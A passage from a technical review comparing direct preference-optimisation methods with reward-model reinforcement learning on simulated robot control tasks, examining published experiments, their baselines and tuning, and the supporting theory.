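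A faulty copy of CPL isn't the reason, because on the original recordings Cho and colleagues came close to CPL's published scores on every task except Plate Slide, where its success rate with dense labels was 45 per cent instead of the published 61. The new data differed from the original in two known ways. It included the steps after each success, which Hejna and colleagues had cut off, and its labels were probably noisier, because Cho and colleagues didn't train the labelling agent on the recorded behaviour. With dense labels, CPL's success rate on Bin Picking fell from 80 per cent on the original data to 23 on the new data, while on Button Press it rose from 25 to 64.

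The training settings may also have contributed. Cho and colleagues list dropout (switching off random parts of the network to reduce overfitting) only for their reproduction of CPL, whereas Hejna and colleagues found that it helped every method.

PPL led P-IQL by 3 to 8 points on average. It won 14 of the 24 combinations, mostly on Bin Picking, Button Press and Drawer Open, and lost on Door Open every time. There, PPL had the highest return but a low success rate, which Cho and colleagues attribute to an imprecise hand-written reward. PPL led CPL by much more, 17 to 26 points, so the choice between the two direct methods mattered more than the choice between PPL and the reward-model method, P-IQL.

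Since PPL and CPL have the same policy network and training data, the policy labels look like the obvious cause of that gap. One ablation complicates this. Cho and colleagues tried PPL without real policy labels, by pretending that each recorded action was the only one its policy could have taken. The score for a segment then becomes

Σ [log π(a_t|s_t) + (1/L) · Σ log π(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})]

where the inner sum runs over the next L steps. Collecting the terms shows that this is CPL's score with more weight on later steps, rising from 1 at the first step to 2 from step L onwards. It contains no information about the original policy, yet on recordings from one policy it did only slightly worse than full PPL. Much of the gain there may come from the different weighting, which CPL could partly copy with a larger α. With two policies the drop was substantial, so real policy labels seem to matter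 when the recordings are mixed.

### Loss functions, coverage and a trained start

Direct methods also differ in their loss function and in whether they divide by a reference policy. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies these choices in theory and on a language-model summarisation task. It doesn't compare direct methods with reward models or test any control task, so its results suggest which design choices to vary in direct methods but not whether those methods outperform reward models.

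The analysis treats DPO and several related methods as one problem. Each method computes z, the difference between two log-ratios, with the sign chosen so that a positive z agrees with the label, and then minimises a loss of z. DPO uses the logistic loss, while IPO, a variant, uses a squared loss around a target value. The bound on the learned policy's error is tighter when the loss curves more sharply around its minimum, because a policy with nearly the best loss must then be close to the best policy. With β = 1, the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.007 at z = 5, whereas the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. In the summarisation test, the squared loss did better, and leaving out the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse.

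The bound also depends on coverage, meaning how well the recordings represent what the best policy would do. Suppose the best HalfCheetah policy always gallops, but only one recorded trajectory in a thousand shows a gallop. The labels then provide very little information about how good galloping is. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov therefore compare the learned policy with the policy that best fits the preferences, which is a weaker benchmark than the best possible policy. They still need the recordings to cover that policy.

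*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted DPO to control. It starts from a policy that already earns a high reward and aims to make it safer without losing reward. A program divides recorded trajectories into preferred ones, with high reward and low cost, and non-preferred ones, with high cost. No person or simulated oracle compares pairs of trajectories.

DPO needs two actions in the same state, which recordings rarely provide. PREFINE takes one action from the recordings and samples the other from the current policy. For a recorded safe action a⁺ and a sampled action a⁻, it minimises

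loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of a⁺ − log-ratio of a⁻]) − λ · log π(a⁺|s)

The last term encourages imitation of the safe recorded actions. When a recorded action is unsafe, the sampled action counts as the better of the two, and the imitation term drops out.

Verma and colleagues tested their method on 12 control tasks and report 60 to 92 per cent fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures while preserving the original reward. The trained starting policy, the imitation term and the preference term could each have contributed. Removing the imitation term caused a catastrophic drop in performance, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adapted DPO loss alone.

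The sampled actions also make the labels unreliable, since an action from the current policy may be as safe as the recorded one. Verma and colleagues found that the mismatch rate fell during training from about 70 to 62 per cent on HalfCheetah and from 54 to 38 per cent on Walker. They define a mismatch as one action being safe and the other unsafe, which is also true of a correctly labelled pair. The actual error rate is therefore unclear, although they treat mismatches as false labels, which would mean that most labels on HalfCheetah were wrong. Testing whether dropping the reward model helps would require giving a reward-model learner the same starting policy and imitation term.

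### Why the ranking may not hold online

Fixed data favours cautious methods, because a policy can't try a new action and find out whether it worked. IQL and CQL are both designed to steer the policy away from actions missing from the data. DPPO and CPL give less weight to the rejected segment, also to keep the policy close to the data. Online, reward-model reinforcement learning would normally use SAC, and too much caution in either approach would limit exploration. A ranking that depended on IQL's difficulty with the pen task, for example, may change once SAC replaces IQL.

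A reward model can score new behaviour without new labels, which a direct method can't do, and this matters more online than on fixed data. Suppose the labelled HalfCheetah segments show speeds of up to 3 metres per second, and the reward model has learned to reward higher speed. If the policy reaches 3.5, the model gives it a higher reward, and SAC can use that reward to reinforce the faster running. In a fixed-data test, the reward model can score only behaviour that has already been recorded.

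The ability helps little if the model's scores are wrong or the reinforcement learning is unstable. Hejna and colleagues gave PPO a reward model trained on the fixed labels and 3.84 million extra steps in the environment, but it still didn't consistently beat CPL. PPO was very sensitive to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and they had to limit the reward to between 0 and 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show how SAC would have done if it had been well tuned, or if its reward model had received new labels.

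Fresh labels can correct a reward model that overrates a new behaviour, and they can settle questions that fixed labels leave open for a direct method. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where the stored pairs compare only the first two and the votes are evenly split. A policy that chooses the actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same CPL loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the data contain no information about the third action. If the second policy could request labels on pairs of its own actions, about 96 per cent of those pairs would include the third action, and the oracle's answers would soon show whether to keep choosing it.

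## Judge the published online comparisons

Zhang and Ying compared Sign-SZPO with Online DPO and a reward model, using the same robots, simulated oracle and starting policy for all three. Online DPO beat the reward model by a wide margin, but the reward model was apparently trained on one batch of labels, collected before its policy began to improve, while Online DPO got fresh labels throughout.

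Three other studies also gather new behaviour during training. Assmus and colleagues test only direct methods, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues test only a reward model, and Khorasani and colleagues compare the two approaches only in a small grid world.

### Two robots and five methods

Zhang and Ying used HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They first trained an expert with PPO on the true reward, recorded 30 of its trajectories, and trained a smaller network to copy them. Every method started from this copy. In each of 1,000 policy iterations, a method ran one pair of trajectories, and 101 simulated judges voted on it. Each experiment used 50 random seeds.

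Besides Online DPO, the reward model with PPO, ZPG and Sign-SZPO, they ran an evolution strategy, which perturbs the policy at random and keeps whichever version the oracle prefers. Like Sign-SZPO, it needs no link function. Online DPO, ZPG and the reward model all assume a logistic one. The experiments used both a logistic oracle and a linear one, whose preference probability rises in a straight line with the return difference until it reaches 1. The average final returns, with the published confidence margins, were:

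| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 536.8 ± 45.4 | 305.1 ± 51.3 | 1,249.8 ± 45.5 | 1,213.3 ± 35.2 |
| Reward model + PPO | 8.7 ± 78.4 | −37.0 ± 57.0 | 194.7 ± 27.0 | 195.0 ± 26.1 |
| Evolution strategy | 168.8 ± 36.1 | 224.2 ± 40.4 | 1,857.7 ± 131.3 | 1,443.2 ± 115.3 |
| ZPG | 1,733.5 ± 72.9 | 1,345.6 ± 44.1 | 3,078.8 ± 86.1 | 2,830.8 ± 100.6 |
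| Sign-SZPO | 1,588.9 ± 95.9 | 1,541.7 ± 107.4 | 3,054.7 ± 90.0 | 3,006.1 ± 93.8 |

Online DPO's lead over the reward model is too large to be due to chance. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the lead with the logistic oracle is about 437 to 619 on HalfCheetah and about 1,002 to 1,108 on Hopper. A return of 8.7 means the cheetah's forward progress barely made up for its torque penalty over 50 seconds. Hopper earns a bonus of 1 for every step it stays upright, and its episode normally ends when it falls, so a return of 195 suggests it fell within the first 200 steps or so.

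With the logistic oracle, ZPG and Sign-SZPO had returns about three times as high as Online DPO's on HalfCheetah and two and a half times as high on Hopper. This comparison is much better controlled than the one between Online DPO and the reward model, because all three methods ran the same number of trajectories and got fresh votes on every pair. Both gaps are also larger, so conclusions about direct methods depend heavily on which one the experimenter picks.

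Online DPO might have done better with other settings. It had to update on a single pair at a time, and the summed log-ratios of two whole trajectories are very noisy. Zhang and Ying tuned its learning rate but don't mention a search over β.

The paper tested larger batches only for Sign-SZPO, on the balancing task CartPole. Over 200 updates, Sign-SZPO learned faster with 4, 16 or 64 rollouts per policy in each update than with one. But 64 rollouts use 64 times as many episodes, so the test doesn't show which batch size works best for a fixed number of episodes.

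### A reward model fitted once

The paper describes the reward-model baseline somewhat inconsistently. In the main text, every algorithm collects one fresh pair of trajectories between policy updates. The appendix calls the baseline "not fully online" and splits it into two phases. Half of its trajectories come from the initial imitation policy and are used to train the reward model, and the other half are used to train the policy with PPO. Later in the appendix, the reward model's data comes from an exploratory policy instead. None of these passages describes updating the reward model after PPO starts.

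If the baseline had the same 2,000 trajectories as the other methods, its reward model learned from about 500 queries, compared with 1,000 for the others. PPO then had a million environment steps to improve the policy, half as many as the others used.

Zhang and Ying cite the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues as the source of this baseline, but the two differ in several ways:

| | Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments | Reward-model baseline for Sign-SZPO |
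|---|---|---|
| When labels arrive | Throughout training | Before PPO starts |
| Whose behaviour they cover | The policy as it changes | The imitation policy, or an exploratory one |
| What the oracle compares | Segments of 1.5 seconds | Whole trajectories |
| Queries | 700 | About 500 |
| Votes per query | 1 | 101 |
| Reward networks | Three, averaged | One |

The timing of the labels probably matters most. Christiano and colleagues' method did poorly on the simulated robots when they collected all the labels at the start of training. The Sign-SZPO baseline is closer to that weakened version than to the full 2017 method.

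The training curves support this explanation. Zhang and Ying report that PPO kept raising the predicted return while the true return fell below that of the imitation policy. PPO was therefore optimising successfully, but the reward was faulty.

If the reward model's data came from the imitation policy, both trajectories in a query showed nearly the same gait, so the labels contained almost no information about other behaviour. A frozen reward model can overrate that behaviour and never be corrected.

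The way the baseline used its votes made this worse. Zhang and Ying argue that the 101 judges don't favour Sign-SZPO unfairly, because Sign-SZPO uses only the majority, while DPO, ZPG and the reward model use the exact share of votes. That is a fair point about the information in each query, but 500 queries with 101 votes each come to more than 50,000 binary answers, which the reward model could have used better if they had been spread over different pairs.

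Tuning also favoured the zeroth-order methods. Zhang and Ying tuned both the perturbation distance and the learning rate for ZPG and Sign-SZPO. For the reward-model baseline, they tuned only PPO's learning rate and took its other settings from standard benchmarks. They don't describe any search over the reward model's settings or say how many values they tried for each method.

### What the gap shows

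This experiment compares the Online DPO cell of the four-cell design with the fixed reward-model cell, so it can't show which method would perform better if both could query preferences online.

The comparison does support the narrower claim that a reward model fitted once to a narrow set of behaviour can ruin a policy that already works. Online DPO did much better with the same oracle. But Online DPO requires collecting labels throughout training, and anyone who can do that has no reason to freeze the reward model.

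The missing experiment would need little new code. The same 500 queries could be spread over the PPO phase, using short segments from recent trajectories, and the reward model could be refit about every 50 iterations. If the cheetah still barely moved, the case against reward models would be much stronger.

Zhang and Ying's own grid-world test suggests that poor coverage was part of the problem. The grid has 25 cells, about half of which carry a reward. The agent makes ten moves per episode, and a random disturbance replaces some of them. Each algorithm collected 1,000 trajectories between updates, and the results are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

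With the logistic oracle, Sign-SZPO only roughly matched the best of the other methods. The reward-model baseline must also have learned something useful with that oracle, because Zhang and Ying report that its return fell a lot when they switched to the linear one. In such a small environment, even a reward model that is never refitted can learn from every state the policy might reach.

DPO with a fixed reference policy did poorly with both oracles. The paper's explanation is that the reference kept the policy too close to it. Online DPO avoided this by updating its reference, but the random moves still violate the assumption behind its loss.

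### The linear oracle was also less consistent

Zhang and Ying used the linear oracle to show that Sign-SZPO tolerates an unknown link function. On the robots, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper when the oracle changed, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. They argue that ZPG still gets the sign of each return difference right but gets its size wrong, which acts like a learning rate that varies uncontrollably.

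The two oracles differ in how consistently they pick the better trajectory, as well as in the shape of their curves. On HalfCheetah, when two returns differ by 50, the logistic oracle picks the better trajectory with probability 0.537 and the linear oracle with probability 0.525. A majority of 101 votes is then right about 77 per cent of the time with the logistic oracle and 69 per cent with the linear one. The linear oracle therefore gave every method less reliable labels on close pairs.

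The evolution strategy assumes no link function, so a mismatch can't affect it, yet it lost 415 points on Hopper. Noisier labels may account for that loss and for some of ZPG's. Sign-SZPO's small losses are more impressive because it handled noisier labels as well as a different link function.

The evidence that the mismatch harmed the other two methods is patchy. Online DPO lost 43 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah but only 3 per cent on Hopper, which is within the margins. Zhang and Ying say that the mismatch also hurt the reward model, but its return on Hopper didn't change, and its 46-point drop on HalfCheetah is also within the margins.

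In the grid world, the oracles differ far more in consistency. With the expertise factors Zhang and Ying chose, a return difference of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.73 with the logistic oracle and 0.52 with the linear one. A learner that assumes the logistic oracle would treat 0.52 as a return difference of 0.08. For DPO, this has about the same effect as multiplying β by 12. The steep losses they report there for DPO and the reward model could come mostly from this change of scale.

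A cleaner test would first adjust the linear oracle until it picks the better behaviour as often as the logistic one, and then compare the two.

### Direct methods on longer episodes

In the SP3O experiments, published in August 2026, Assmus and colleagues tested how direct methods perform as episodes get longer. They trained Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer from random parameters for 100 updates of 10 trajectories each, with 100 seeds at each of several episode lengths. They then measured the final policy's average reward per step without action noise. They left out robots whose episodes often end early, so the study has no counterpart to the Hopper results.

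One of the methods, P3O, is a direct method designed for language models. Like SP3O, it turns votes into estimated return differences and limits how far each update can move the policy, but it compares whole trajectories. The table shows how the reward per step changed as episodes got longer:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| P3O | Flat | Flat | Fell |
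| ZPG | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| SP3O | Rose | Flat | Rose |

At the longest episode length, at least one version of SP3O beat all the other methods on each robot. Assmus and colleagues tried SP3O with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, so it had three chances to come first. With 100 seeds, luck matters little, but a user wouldn't know in advance which segment length to choose.

Two features of the design favoured SP3O more as episodes got longer, the first being the number of labels. Assmus and colleagues matched the number of timesteps the oracle viewed for each method. With 20-step segments, SP3O would therefore get 225 pairs per update with 100-step episodes and 2,250 with 1,000-step episodes, while online DPO got 45 at either length. SP3O's growing advantage could therefore come partly from having more labels.

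The second is DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Assmus and colleagues scaled the expertise factor down with episode length but list a single value of β, 0.1. Each unit of KL divergence is therefore penalised as much as losing 1 unit of return in 100-step episodes, and 10 units in 1,000-step episodes. The same change to the policy at every step also produces ten times as much divergence over the longer episode, so the total penalty is 100 times as large, while the return is only about ten times as large. This may have limited Online DPO's improvement on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, although the method improved on Ant under the same penalty. Tuning β separately for each episode length would show how much of the decline comes from the penalty.

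Tests of SP3O's parts are more informative about what makes it work. With 1,000-step episodes, replacing its limit on each action's probability ratio with a KL penalty lowered the return on Ant and HalfCheetah but made no clear difference on Swimmer. The choice of policy for weighting the second segment in each pair mattered only on Ant.

The experiment that showed the best segment length on HalfCheetah growing with the viewing budget used 4,000 seeds and six budgets, ranging from a sixteenth of the main experiment's budget to twice that budget. With 4,000 runs, an experiment can detect a difference as small as about 6 per cent of the standard deviation between runs, so the exact length may matter little in practice.

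Assmus and colleagues argue that reward models need extra memory and computation and can overfit, but they didn't test one, so their results rank only direct methods. An Online DPO run in their study used 4,500 queries with 50 votes each, and an SP3O run used many more answers. PEBBLE, a reward-model method, used 1,400 queries to match SAC trained on the true reward on the Control Suite's Cheetah-run. The robots, rewards and oracles differ, so this doesn't prove that PEBBLE would win here, but it suggests that the study should have included a reward model.

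### ZPG's results vary with the set-up

Three of these studies tested ZPG and got very different results. Zhang and Ying found it was the best method on HalfCheetah with the logistic oracle, 145 points ahead of Sign-SZPO. Assmus and colleagues found that its reward per step fell as episodes got longer on all three robots. Khorasani and colleagues could not get it to perform well in a grid world, even after normalising and clipping its gradients.

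A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the decline in the SP3O study, because Zhang and Ying, who invented ZPG, co-authored that paper. But the two studies used different set-ups. In the Sign-SZPO experiments, ZPG started from an imitation policy and made 1,000 updates with a perturbation distance of 0.3 on HalfCheetah. In the SP3O experiments, it started from random parameters and made 100 updates with a distance of 0.1. ZPG makes little progress per update because its search directions are random, so having fewer updates should reduce its performance more than that of gradient methods.

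The poor grid-world result is harder to interpret because it could reflect either the method or Khorasani and colleagues' version of it. They asked for the original code, but it was under review, so they wrote their own from the ZPG paper and matched its settings closely. The grid world also comes from the ZPG paper, and both teams that reused it changed details such as how often a move goes wrong.

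### DFA's preferences came from rewards

In their robot experiments, Khorasani and colleagues ran DFA and SAC on six control tasks, including Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid, with five seeds and 10 million environment steps per run. Both methods learned Q-values from the numerical reward, and DFA used its Q-values to generate the preferences it trained on, so neither method queried a preference oracle.

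DFA matched or beat SAC on Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid, with smoother learning curves. It also learned a continuous version of the mountain-car task, on which SAC failed with every setting tried. The paper concludes that numerical rewards "can be dropped without losing performance" if the preferences agree with the optimal Q-values. The experiment doesn't show this, because the preferences depended on numerical rewards throughout.

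It does test the policy update. Given Q-values learned from the same kind of reward, training on comparisons between actions worked about as well as SAC's usual update. This suggests that a loss based on log-probabilities is not in itself a handicap in continuous control, at least when a learned critic can judge single actions. A direct method that gets only one preference label for each pair of 1,000-step trajectories has a much harder problem.

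SAC may also have been weaker than usual in these runs. Its replay buffer held only 20,000 transitions, while common implementations keep a million. With 32 parallel copies of the environment, the buffer held about the last 625 steps from each, less than one episode on many of these tasks.

A separate grid-world experiment did use preferences alone. The agent made 20 moves per episode, 40 per cent of them reversed at random. The majority of 500 simulated votes decided the label for each pair of trajectories. DFA learned faster than the reward-model baselines and came close to PPO trained on the true reward. The comparison also included Online DPO and ZPG, and again used only five seeds.

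Here too, the reward model finished training before PPO began. One version trained it on 200,000 environment steps, which matches the 5,000 trajectory pairs in the list of settings. The other used twice as many, but that didn't close the gap. With 25 cells and four actions, the reward model had only 100 numbers to learn, so poor coverage is a less convincing explanation for the gap than it is on HalfCheetah.

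Differences in the amount of policy training might better explain the results. Khorasani and colleagues say that all methods had the same number of environment interactions, but they list 1,000 PPO iterations for the learned reward and 100,000 for the true reward. Iterations can differ in length, so this doesn't prove that the learned-reward baseline stopped early, but a reader can't rule that out.

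DFA's own result depended heavily on tuning. With its parameter α at 1, it learned almost nothing, and it did best at 0.001.

### A reward model that keeps learning

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues provide the missing half of the comparison, a reward model that keeps getting new labels, but without a direct method to compare it with. Their basic method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the reward's weights from all the preference labels so far.
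2. Draw a random set of weights near that estimate, with more variation where the labels leave more doubt.
3. Train a policy with PPO on the reward given by those weights.
4. Compare trajectories from the new policy with trajectories from the previous one, and add the labels to the dataset.

The random draw makes the agent explore. If the labels don't yet show whether a behaviour is good, some draws will give it a high reward, and the resulting policy will try it. The next comparisons then show whether the behaviour is good.

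On the cart-and-pole task, run in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator with 30 PPO steps per round, the basic method and two versions that collect labels in batches were competitive with PPO on the true reward. The labels compared whole trajectories, so combining trajectory labels with PPO isn't enough to make a reward model fail. This strengthens the suspicion that the frozen model was the main problem in the Sign-SZPO experiments.

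The task was much easier than HalfCheetah, though. The learner was given the features that make up the reward and only had to find their weights. A neural network that has to learn the whole reward from states and actions can be wrong in many more ways, and PPO can exploit those errors.

### What each study held equal

None of these four studies runs Online DPO against a continually updated reward model on a robot. The table shows what each one does control:

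| Study and task | Same for the methods compared | What differed | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ying, robots | Starting policy, policy network, votes per query, total trajectories (as described) | Timing of labels, number of queries, settings tuned | No updates described after PPO starts |
| Assmus and colleagues, robots | Random start, trajectories per update, votes per query; viewed timesteps except for ZPG | Number of queries and answers, information about later steps | None |
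| Khorasani and colleagues, robots | Environment steps, true reward, buffer and batch size | Policy update, tuned settings | None |
| Khorasani and colleagues, grid world | Environment steps (as described), type of policy | Timing of labels, possibly PPO iterations | Fitted before PPO |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, cart and pole | PPO as the learner, task | Number and choice of queries | Refitted throughout, with no direct method |

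In all four studies, the researchers who ran the baselines had also invented one of the competing methods. Zhang and Ying helped create ZPG, Sign-SZPO and SP3O, so all the robot results for Online DPO in this table come from one group. Their many seeds reduce the role of chance but don't make up for a weak baseline. On fixed preference data, DPPO's lead disappeared when a different team reran the baseline.

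## Check the outcome against theory and language-model evidence

An experimenter who compares Online DPO with a continually updated reward model has no earlier robot result to check the outcome against, but can partly rely on theory instead. Theory gives conditions under which reward-model RL and DPO must tie, and it predicts which will win when those conditions fail in certain ways.

### When the two methods tie

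*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves that direct preference optimisation and reward-model reinforcement learning end with the same policy under three conditions: both train on the same labelled pairs, both minimise their losses exactly, and the reward model can represent the policies' implicit rewards and no others, ignoring added constants. A policy's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio to the reference policy.

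The proof is short. Both sides minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. For a single decision, reinforcement learning on that function then maximises

average implicit reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_DPO)

The right-hand side is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π is the DPO policy, so reinforcement learning returns that same policy.

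The argument doesn't require either method to be able to represent the true reward, and it also holds when both query preferences online. If both methods start from the same policy and fit the same function in the first round, they sample from the same policy in the second, and so on. If one method wins in an experiment, the two must have differed in their data, their optimisation or what they could represent.

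On HalfCheetah, the two methods differ from the start in the rewards they can represent. If a Gaussian policy has the same fixed standard deviation as its reference, its log-ratio is linear in the torque, so its implicit reward in a given state can only rise or fall steadily as the torque increases. A reward network can also learn nonlinear rewards, such as the torque penalty, which is smallest at zero torque and grows in both directions.

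### Which side wins when one is too limited

The same paper analyses the case of unlimited labels on pairs from the reference policy. It scores a policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy class represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
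| Yes | No | Reward-model RL does at least as well as DPO, with or without online sampling |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as reward-model RL |
| No | No, but the two sides can represent the same rewards | Reward-model RL and fixed-data DPO tie, and Online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one side can represent more than the other | Either can win |

The simplest example has three actions, which can stand for torques of +1, 0 and −1 on the cheetah's thigh. A strong push in either direction earns a reward of 1, and no push earns 0. The reference policy takes each action a third of the time, β is 0.1 and the expertise factor is 1.

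When the policy's log-ratio is linear in the torque, its value at 0 (no push) always lies halfway between its values at −1 and +1 (the two pushes). The oracle prefers either push to no push with probability 0.73. Raising the log-ratio at +1 above its value at 0 fits half of these labels better, but it also lowers the log-ratio at −1 below its value at 0, which fits the other half worse. The two effects cancel, so DPO leaves the policy unchanged. Reward-model RL with the correct reward picks one of the pushes and takes it almost every time.

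Now reverse the limits. The policy can take any three probabilities, but the reward model has to be linear in the torque. The same cancellation gives a flat reward, and reinforcement learning has nothing to improve. DPO splits its choices almost evenly between the two pushes. The scores come to:

| What has to be linear | Reward-model RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's log-ratio | 0.89 | 0.67 |
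| The reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Online sampling does not always improve DPO's result in the first case. In a numerical example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1 and a fixed reference, Online DPO ends at the same poor policy as fixed-data DPO. With a fixed reference, if the policy tilts towards one push, that push gets a higher log-ratio than the other, and training on labels that rate the two equally reduces the tilt. Resetting the reference every round removes this correction, so a small tilt puts the favoured push into more pairs, which tilts the policy further. The failure is therefore unlikely to affect Online DPO with an updated reference.

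Online DPO beats both other methods in one case, but there the reward model is trained only on pairs from the reference policy. The example changes the rewards to 24 for one push, 12 for the other and 0 for no push. With fixed pairs, DPO cannot fit all the labels, so it compromises between them and gets an average reward of about 15.8. Online DPO samples the poor actions less and less often, so their labels lose influence, and its average reward reaches about 21.0. By the tie argument, the reward-model method should improve just as much if it could represent the same rewards and query preferences about its own policy's behaviour.

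### What changes when labels are limited

An older analysis from 2024, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, covers fixed preference data with n labelled pairs. It assumes a single decision, a reward that is a weighted sum of d_R features, and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. With exact optimisation, the shortfall from the best possible reward is roughly:

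- reward-model RL: √(d_R / n) + cost of staying near the reference
- DPO: d_P / (β · n) + cost of staying near the reference

The first term in each line also has a multiplier that grows when the pairs cover the features poorly. If we ignore multipliers and constants and assume 100 features on each side and β = 0.1, the first term with 1,000 pairs is 0.32 for reward-model RL and 1.0 for DPO. With 10,000 pairs, both are 0.1. With 100,000, DPO's is smaller, at 0.01 compared with 0.03.

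DPO improves faster, but the part of its shortfall that comes from staying near the reference does not shrink while β is fixed. Lowering β reduces that part but raises DPO's first term. The best compromise sets β in proportion to √(d_P / n), which makes DPO's shortfall proportional to √(d_P / n) as well. The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. According to the analysis, the policy usually does in multi-step tasks.

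If the features cannot represent the true reward, reward-model RL has an extra error of up to twice the mismatch, however many labels it gets. For DPO, the extra error is at most β times the KL divergence between the best policy its features allow and the best policy overall. According to the analysis, DPO's extra error can vanish if β is lowered as labels accumulate, provided the divergence stays bounded.

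That condition is hard to meet because β times this divergence equals the gap between the two policies' scores. If no available policy scores within 0.1 of the best, lowering β raises the divergence and the error stays at 0.1 or more. DPO therefore has an advantage only if the policy class contains a policy close to the best one, which agrees with the results for unlimited labels.

### Why a reward can be easier to learn than its policy

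Even when both methods can represent the right answer, one may need fewer labels to find it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a task in which a policy chooses two words in turn. The reward for the first word depends on only k of its d features. Reward-model training can exploit this with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to zero.

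DPO can't use the same shortcut. In the best policy, the probability of the first word depends on its own reward plus the value of whatever can follow it, and in this task that value depends on many features. With constants left out, the squared errors in the predicted reward differences are:

- reward model: at most √(k · log d / n)
- DPO: at least d / n

With 1,000 features, 5 of them relevant, and 5,000 labels, the reward model's error is at most 0.08 and DPO's is at least 0.2. These bounds guarantee a gap in error only up to about 29,000 labels, and the corresponding bounds on policy quality guarantee one only up to about 3,000. The proof also assumes that both methods have the correct weights for the second word, and it concerns the rewards of this kind that are hardest for DPO. It shows that a large gap can occur but doesn't establish how often one does.

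The mechanism is plausible for HalfCheetah, where the reward depends only on forward speed and squared torques. The best policy has to turn 17 numbers into the right six torques at every point in the stride. Both methods have to learn that mapping, but reward-model RL can learn it from simulated steps, which need no labels, while DPO has to learn it from the oracle's answers. Reward-model RL's advantage would shrink if the reward depended on dozens of subtle features of the cheetah's gait.

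### Coverage

For fixed-data DPO, the labelled pairs have to cover both the best policy's behaviour and behaviour that training might wrongly drift towards, because DPO's loss, like CPL's, does nothing to prevent a shift to an action that no stored pair contains. For example, if the probability of such an action rises from 0.01 under the reference policy to 0.8, while the probabilities of the other actions shrink in proportion, DPO's loss stays the same.

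A method that samples from its current policy would soon draw that action. Reward-model RL could then measure a KL penalty of 0.32 at β = 0.1 without new labels. The change would be worthwhile only if the reward model rated the action more than about 0.4 above the others. Online DPO would query the oracle about the action. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* cites proofs from 2024 that online DPO needs less coverage than fixed-data DPO.

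Sampling from the current policy helps only if that policy sometimes tries the right behaviour. Xie and colleagues point out that both PPO with a reward model and Online DPO can fail when the reference policy has poor coverage. They add that even with good coverage, drawing both behaviours in a pair from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small. XPO, their version of DPO with an exploration bonus, therefore draws one behaviour in each pair from another policy.

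XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference policy with a weaker requirement called coverability. Coverability is measured against the sampling distribution that best covers all the policies under consideration. It is the largest factor by which any of those policies makes a trajectory more likely than that distribution does. Suppose there are two actions and the reference takes the better one once in 1,000 tries. A policy that always takes the better action is 1,000 times as likely to take it as the reference is, but only twice as likely as a policy that chooses between the two evenly. Coverability is therefore at most 2.

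Under deterministic dynamics, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds falls short of the best regularised policy by at most a constant times

√(coverability · log(number of policies) / T)

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The bound avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that Xie and colleagues prove for Online DPO with a fixed reference.

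This bound depends on the coverability of whole trajectories, which matters more for robots than for text. In a deterministic grid world with 25 cells, four actions and ten moves, each step has at most 100 combinations of cell and action, but each starting cell has about a million possible action sequences. Standard reinforcement learning can have guarantees that depend on coverage of state-action pairs, but Xie and colleagues expect methods based on DPO's loss to need coverage of trajectories. For language models, the two kinds of coverage are the same because each state contains all the text so far.

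### Which assumptions fail in control

The proofs rely on several conditions that a robot experiment breaks:

| Assumption | What happens in control |
|---|---|
| One decision, or deterministic transitions | HalfCheetah comes close, but a robot that random shoves disturb does not |
| Log-ratios stay within a limit (XPO) | A Gaussian density has no upper limit, so the experimenter has to impose one |
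| Returns are small in the units of the Bradley-Terry model (XPO) | A return of 2,000 with an expertise factor of 0.01 counts as 20, and the constant in the bound contains e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The learner optimises exactly | SAC and PPO can stall or exploit errors, and XPO's loss can have several local minima |
| The reference policy stays fixed | Online DPO for control usually resets it every round |
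| Staying near the reference is part of the goal | The experimenter scores only the true return |

XPO's bound is therefore useful as a reason to explore, but not for estimating how many queries HalfCheetah needs. The dynamics assumption also matters less for reward-model RL than for DPO, because random transitions make reinforcement learning harder but don't invalidate the loss for fitting a reward model to returns.

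### Language-model experiments

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also reports experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), each run with three seeds. A separate model that scores harmlessness served as the oracle. The experiments weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its final layers.

Reward-model RL beat Online DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak. Online DPO won when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was strong or weak. When both were strong, reward-model RL gained a clear advantage as the scale of the rewards increased.

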